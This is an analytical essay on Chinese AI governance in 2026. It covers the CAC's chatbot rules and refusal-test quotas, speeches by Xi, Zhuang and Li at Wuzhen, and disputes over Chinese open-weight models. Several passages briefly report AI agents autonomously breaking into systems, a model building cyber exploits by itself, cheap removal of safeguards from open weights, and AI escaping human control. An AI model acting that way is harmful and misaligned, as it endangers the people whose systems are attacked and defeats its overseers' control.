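The CAC's basic domestic rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which it issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research that stays inside a company or services only for users abroad.

A provider must uphold "core socialist values". Its service may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The rules also ban terrorist content, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, including most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. When illegal content appears, the provider must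 stop it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. China was therefore already enforcing at home the requirements that the Initiative would set out for AI suppliers everywhere.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, set numerical requirements for the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is violations of core socialist values. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each of the two smaller sets, the model has to refuse at least 285 of the first and no more than 15 of the second. Since the second set includes questions about China's political system and history,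 the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects and can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept most of this approach.

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks. Zhuang's count of more than 1,300 filed services, published in December 2026, suggests that the filing system is heavily used.

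China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance and carries no penalties. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. The second version sorts risks into three types: risks in the technology itself, risks in its applications, and wider effects on society. Li reported that Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, called it a shift "from reactive regulation to proactive governance".

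### Does "safety" include political control?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The security assessment in China's domestic rules tests a chatbot for subversive content as well as for discrimination and invasion of privacy, so a model could fail by criticising the Party too freely.

Zhuang's People's Daily interview suggests that he puts online propaganda and the removal of harmful content first. He began his review of the previous five years with them and mentioned AI governance only in a phrase under cybersecurity. He said the CAC had removed 814 million items between 2021 and 2024. His later *Qiushi* article gives a figure of 828 million for 2021 to 2025, which would leave only 14 million for all of 2025, after an average of more than 200 million a year. A change in the counting method seems more likely than such a steep fall.

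In *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), an introduction to a translated report on a Politburo meeting that November, the Georgetown research centre CSET observed that the Party still worries about controlling online discussion. CSET judged that Xi nevertheless sees AI as more of a help than a threat to that control. If so, the CAC has reason to want AI both safe from misuse and useful for censorship, and its officials can describe both aims in the same words.

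No official at Wuzhen is on record answering this criticism directly. The nearest reply is Lu's statement that "high-level security does not constrain innovation — it safeguards it". There is some evidence for this, since Chinese firms have built strong models under these rules. The statement addresses companies' worries about cost, but not the political content of the rules.

The Initiative contains a better reply, which is that countries should respect one another's policy differences. China does not ask foreign governments to adopt core socialist values, and every state bans some speech. But the Chinese rules protect the Party's hold on power, while German law against Holocaust denial, for instance, does not shield the German government from criticism. The reply is also only an argument against foreign interference, and does not help a Chinese user who wants a different answer from a chatbot.

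Governments can still cooperate on some risks despite this disagreement. They could agree on how to test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon without settling what it may say about the Party. A general promise to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable", Li Mingzheng's phrase at Wuzhen, is less useful because governments can sign it with different dangers in mind.

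## 2026: open models and human control of AI

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhuang's main statements on AI that autumn rest on it. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four points:

- Openness. Countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and apply AI throughout the economy.
- Security. They should use laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". They should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.
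- Culture. AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations.
- Governance. Countries should recognise the UN's important role and agree on a global framework "at an early date".

Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a phrase AI safety researchers use for systems that stop accepting human direction. He did not explain what human control requires or which AI abilities or events would count as losing it. He was more specific about aid, promising that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

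He also welcomed the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed up, according to a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website (2026). Unlike the WIC, the organization is made up of states, so it could in time write rules that governments accept.

### Zhuang's speech at the main forum

In Lu's summary, Zhuang's speech of 3 November consists of four problems, each with a response.

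| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Unusually rapid innovation | Encourage open source and sharing, apply digital technology in industry, and let the whole world benefit |
| Complex and varied risks | Balance development with security, put people first, and keep technology "reliable and controllable" and cyberspace stable |
| Cultures that increasingly meet and mix | Build platforms for exchange, and use digital tools to preserve and renew each culture |
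| Harder questions of governance | Consult and share, fully respect every country's cyber sovereignty, and build a fairer system for governing the global internet |

The four subjects and their order are Xi's. The sentence on open source is also mostly Xi's wording, since Zhuang quotes most of the same words in his signed article and credits them to Xi.

Xi spoke about governing AI and did not mention sovereignty, whereas Zhuang returned to governing the internet and reintroduced cyber sovereignty. This part of the speech probably owes the most to Zhuang's own agency, which has defended the principle for years and would lose influence if AI became a separate subject with its own institutions.

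The summary does not contain the phrase "human control" either. "Controllable" is weaker because it does not specify who has control. If a government could switch off any chatbot in its territory, the AI there would be controllable even if the people using it had no say.

### The signed article

Zhuang's article appeared in the tenth issue of 2026 of *Zhongguo Wangxin*, the CAC's magazine, and Guangming Online reposted it early on 3 November, before he spoke. Of the twelve passages he marks as quotations from Xi, eight match the July speech and the other four are not in it.

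Four times in the first half, Zhuang describes a set of problems himself and then quotes Xi for the answer. The demand that AI stay under human control appears only in a quotation. In his own words, Zhuang calls for AI that is "safe and controllable" and for respect for human agency.

The list of risks, by contrast, is in his own sentences:

- *Security.* Cyberattacks and data leaks continue, while AI adds opaque algorithms, flawed data, AI-driven manipulation and break-ins that AI agents carry out autonomously.
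- *Culture and personal life.* Deepfakes make it harder to know what is true. Dependence on humanlike AI services damages real relationships, and biased algorithms get in the way of exchange between cultures.
- *Development.* Poorer countries lack computing facilities, good datasets and trained people, and technical barriers keep the cost of entry high.

At Qufu in 2023, the risks Zhuang named were misused data and algorithmic discrimination. The break-ins are different because the AI system itself carries them out. Zhuang gives no example and does not say how likely he thinks they are. He also leaves out subversive content, which his agency's domestic rules put first.

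#### The complaint about security

Zhuang blames "hegemonism" and protectionism for damaging cooperation. He says unnamed countries worsen the fragmentation of AI governance by treating technology, data and rules too much as matters of security and politics. He surely means the United States above all, given its restrictions on advanced chips. The complaint builds on Xi's remark about overstretching national security.

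The argument has some merit, since engineers who cannot buy the same chips or use the same models will find it harder to agree on common tests. But a few lines earlier, Zhuang also writes that the new technologies have expanded the scope of national security, which an American official would say to defend chip controls. His own agency cited national security when it withheld its full decision against DiDi. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* described the cybersecurity measures that preceded the Shanghai conference as "tit-for-tat". Neither Xi nor Zhuang offers a test for distinguishing excessive security measures from reasonable ones, so each government can keep calling the other's measures "excessive".

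#### The remedies

Zhuang devotes most of the second half of the article to what countries should do together. He wants joint work on AI, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, more computing centres, cheaper access to computing power and data, and easier but secure flows of data across borders. He asks governments to share information about cyberattacks, cooperate in law enforcement and reject an arms race in cyberspace. For AI, he proposes joint risk assessments and help for developing countries to protect themselves. He also wants countries to digitise their cultural heritage, cooperate on online ethics, and write AI rules and technical standards together, using the UN's existing mechanisms and respecting each country's sovereignty and model of governance.

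The proposals for joint risk assessment and shared standards could be useful, since they do not depend on political agreement. But the article sets no capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer would have to add safeguards or withhold a model. Autonomous hacking would be an obvious candidate for a threshold, since Zhuang has already named it as a risk. The article also gives no timetable and no way for one country to check what another is doing.

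Zhuang gives no precise threshold for "safe and controllable" when he addresses other countries. A senior official's magazine article is not the place for technical detail, and Western ministers' speeches are often just as vague, but Chinese regulators can write a precise threshold when they want one. The 2024 requirements for chatbots inside China, for example, specified how many questions out of 300 a model had to refuse.

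### Li Qiang's opening speech

Premier Li had spoken that morning. According to Wu and Shang's summary, he said that technology should serve people's development and raised four concerns: the relationship between people and machines, the ethics of algorithms, the security of an economy that runs on digital systems, and the digital divide. Li said that people must keep the leading role and that machines should be their trusted tools. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026) reports that he warned against technology that would "make humans subordinate". This is closer to Xi's point about human control than anything in the summary of Zhuang's speech.

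| | Xi, July (full text) | Li, November (summaries) | Zhuang's speech (summary) | Zhuang's article (full text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Encourage open source | Share knowledge and transfer technology | Encourage open source | Quotes Xi on open source |
| Control | AI always under human control | People lead; machines are tools | "Reliable and controllable" technology | Quotes Xi; otherwise "safe and controllable" |
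| Other countries' security measures | Opposes overstretching national security | Respects "legitimate" concerns; opposes a "digital iron curtain" | Nothing reported | Certain countries worsen fragmentation |
| Cyber sovereignty | Not mentioned | Nothing reported | Full respect | Respect, along with each country's model of governance |

Li is the most conciliatory of the three men on security, because he accepts that other countries may have good reasons for caution. He did not say who decides which concerns are legitimate.

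### The committee's safety report

At the main forum, Zeng Yi presented a report from the WIC's AI committee on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It compares what governments have done, whereas the previous year's report recommended a global system. According to Cong's *让人工智能用得起、用得好* (2026), the new report assesses 24 countries on 130 indicators under six headings, including institution-building, technical testing and whether anyone takes responsibility for carrying out the rules.

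The main finding is that only half of the 24 countries have built institutional rules for AI safety and governance. Cong applies the figure to the whole world, but the proportion elsewhere may well be lower if the researchers chose countries with active AI industries. She gives no scores for individual countries, including China. It is also hard to tell how much a good score would mean, since a country can have rules that do little. Zeng said that every country is a primary school pupil in the face of AI's development and its safety problems.

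The exercise comes closer to verification than anything Zhuang proposed, because it compares governments against a common list. But researchers produced it for a body that Zhuang chairs, and it does not require any government to respond.

### The case for open models

The summit's theme was open source, and the organisers unveiled an *Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence* at the main forum. According to Science and Technology Daily, the initiative contains 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trust, dialogue and governance, and shared benefits. State television's summary, carried in JRJ's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议* (2026), begins with the fact that few countries or companies have the computing power, data and people to build a large general-purpose model. It lists proposals for shared computing power and datasets, a seed fund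 for open-source projects, and support for developing countries that want to adapt open models locally. The summary does not give the fund's size or identify who would pay into it.

The commentary on *Qiushi*'s website gives a fuller argument for the initiative. Small companies in developing countries cannot afford to train a large model and struggle to keep paying for the best closed ones, while an open model costs them much less. The commentator also argues on moral grounds that because AI companies train their models on the writing of many cultures and rely on decades of published science, no country or company should "privatise" the result. The commentator's examples of privatisation are a country trying to monopolise chips and companies whose terms of use exclude whole regions.

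The argument about cost is strong. Xinhua reported, for example, that Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build Sunflower, which gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. The moral claim is weaker because it would seem to require every company, including Chinese ones, to release its best model, and no Chinese official at Wuzhen is on record asking for that.

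Open models also suit cyber sovereignty. A government that downloads one can run it on its own servers and retrain it to fit local law, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Zhuang did not make this argument in Lu's summary, but it may help explain why he could encourage open source and call for respecting sovereignty in the same speech.

Xinhua reported in July that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times and that developers had made over 170,000 variants of a single Chinese model. In March, Luong (2026) had counted more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. She described a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

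### What DeepSeek and Qwen staff said about safety

Openness and control are harder to reconcile than Zhuang suggests in his speech. A company with a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can filter requests, fix a fault for everyone at once and block users who abuse the service. Once a company releases a model's weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour), it cannot do any of these things to copies that other people run.

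Two Chinese developers acknowledged the problem at the same forum where Zhuang spoke. Guangming Online's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”* (2026) reports that Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on the Qwen language models at Alibaba, listed three additional risks of open models:

- The developer cannot take back a release, so a fault that comes to light later stays in circulation.
- There is no outer layer of protection. Safety depends on what the developer trained into the model, and other people may find ways around it.
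- Openness spreads AI faster, so governance has to make sure that developers release it more responsibly.

Liu agreed with Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, who had also spoken about the risks. Gao said that closed models carry them too and that malice can come from people or from AI itself, but he accepted that releasing a model may make such problems worse. In response, his colleagues were analysing their models and limiting some abilities of the open versions. Liu thought that restricting openness would not solve the problem by itself, and that laws and technical standards were also needed.

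Gao is right that closed models are not safe by default, but only open models can't be recalled after something goes wrong. Limiting abilities before release is the more promising measure because it works even when nobody can withdraw the model. However, it makes open models less useful, and it requires a capability threshold, which is a rule for deciding which abilities are too dangerous.

Nii Quaynor, an internet pioneer from Ghana, told the summit that openness does not require everything to be public, but that restrictions should be justified, proportionate and transparent.

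### The American objection

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, reported that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good, which are roughly Mwebaze's reasons.

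The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months on the inquiry and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen make four main charges.

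An American developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also cite press reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

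The chairmen say Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, then change the terms once users depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in an April letter that federal testing had found that leading Chinese models repeated Party-approved narratives far more often than American models did.

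The chairmen accuse Chinese companies of using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models, and of training their own models on those outputs, a technique called distillation.

The charge of misuse is the strongest. Liu's account of open models supports it, and it matches the risk of autonomous break-ins in Zhuang's article. But the chairmen's remedies are poorly suited to preventing misuse. Smalley reports that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a record of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would not stop criminals from using Chinese models, and the safeguards on an equally capable American open model could be removed just as easily.

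The case on dependence is more mixed. Beijing cannot take back a copy of an open model that Airbnb has already downloaded, so the same property that makes the model unsafe to release also protects its users. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post, notes that Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on US servers, that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, and that the committees did not allege any lawbreaking in the portions it had reviewed. Huawei's equipment is therefore an imperfect comparison.

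Companies would still miss later versions if China withheld them, and they may come to rely on more than the model. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute as saying that Alibaba was opening up its "whole AI technology stack", including affordable computing power. He meant this as a benefit to small developers, but customers who also rent the computing power are much easier to cut off than those who only download the model.

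A user can retrain an open model to correct its political content, but only after noticing the problem. That is difficult when another company has renamed the model and built it into a product.

### The Chinese replies

The known official replies came before the House report, in response to earlier American accusations of copying. In July, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that threats of sanctions over distillation lacked factual and legal grounds and were "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September, US agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making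 unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

Neither spokesperson addressed the alleged fake accounts. The *Qiushi* commentator does not mention distillation, but the complaint about terms of use that exclude whole regions could serve as a partial defence, since a company that thinks a ban is unfair may feel entitled to evade it. An unfair ban would not by itself make the copying lawful.

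China can more fairly reply that the Americans want much the same thing. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill suggests that some American politicians object mainly to the models being Chinese.

No official reply addresses the fact that safeguards can be removed from open models. The best available answer is still Liu's appeal to laws and technical standards. China's rules for generative AI do not bind someone who runs a copy of Qwen in Kampala or Chicago. Under Zhuang's principle of sovereignty, regulating that use falls to the Ugandan or American government.
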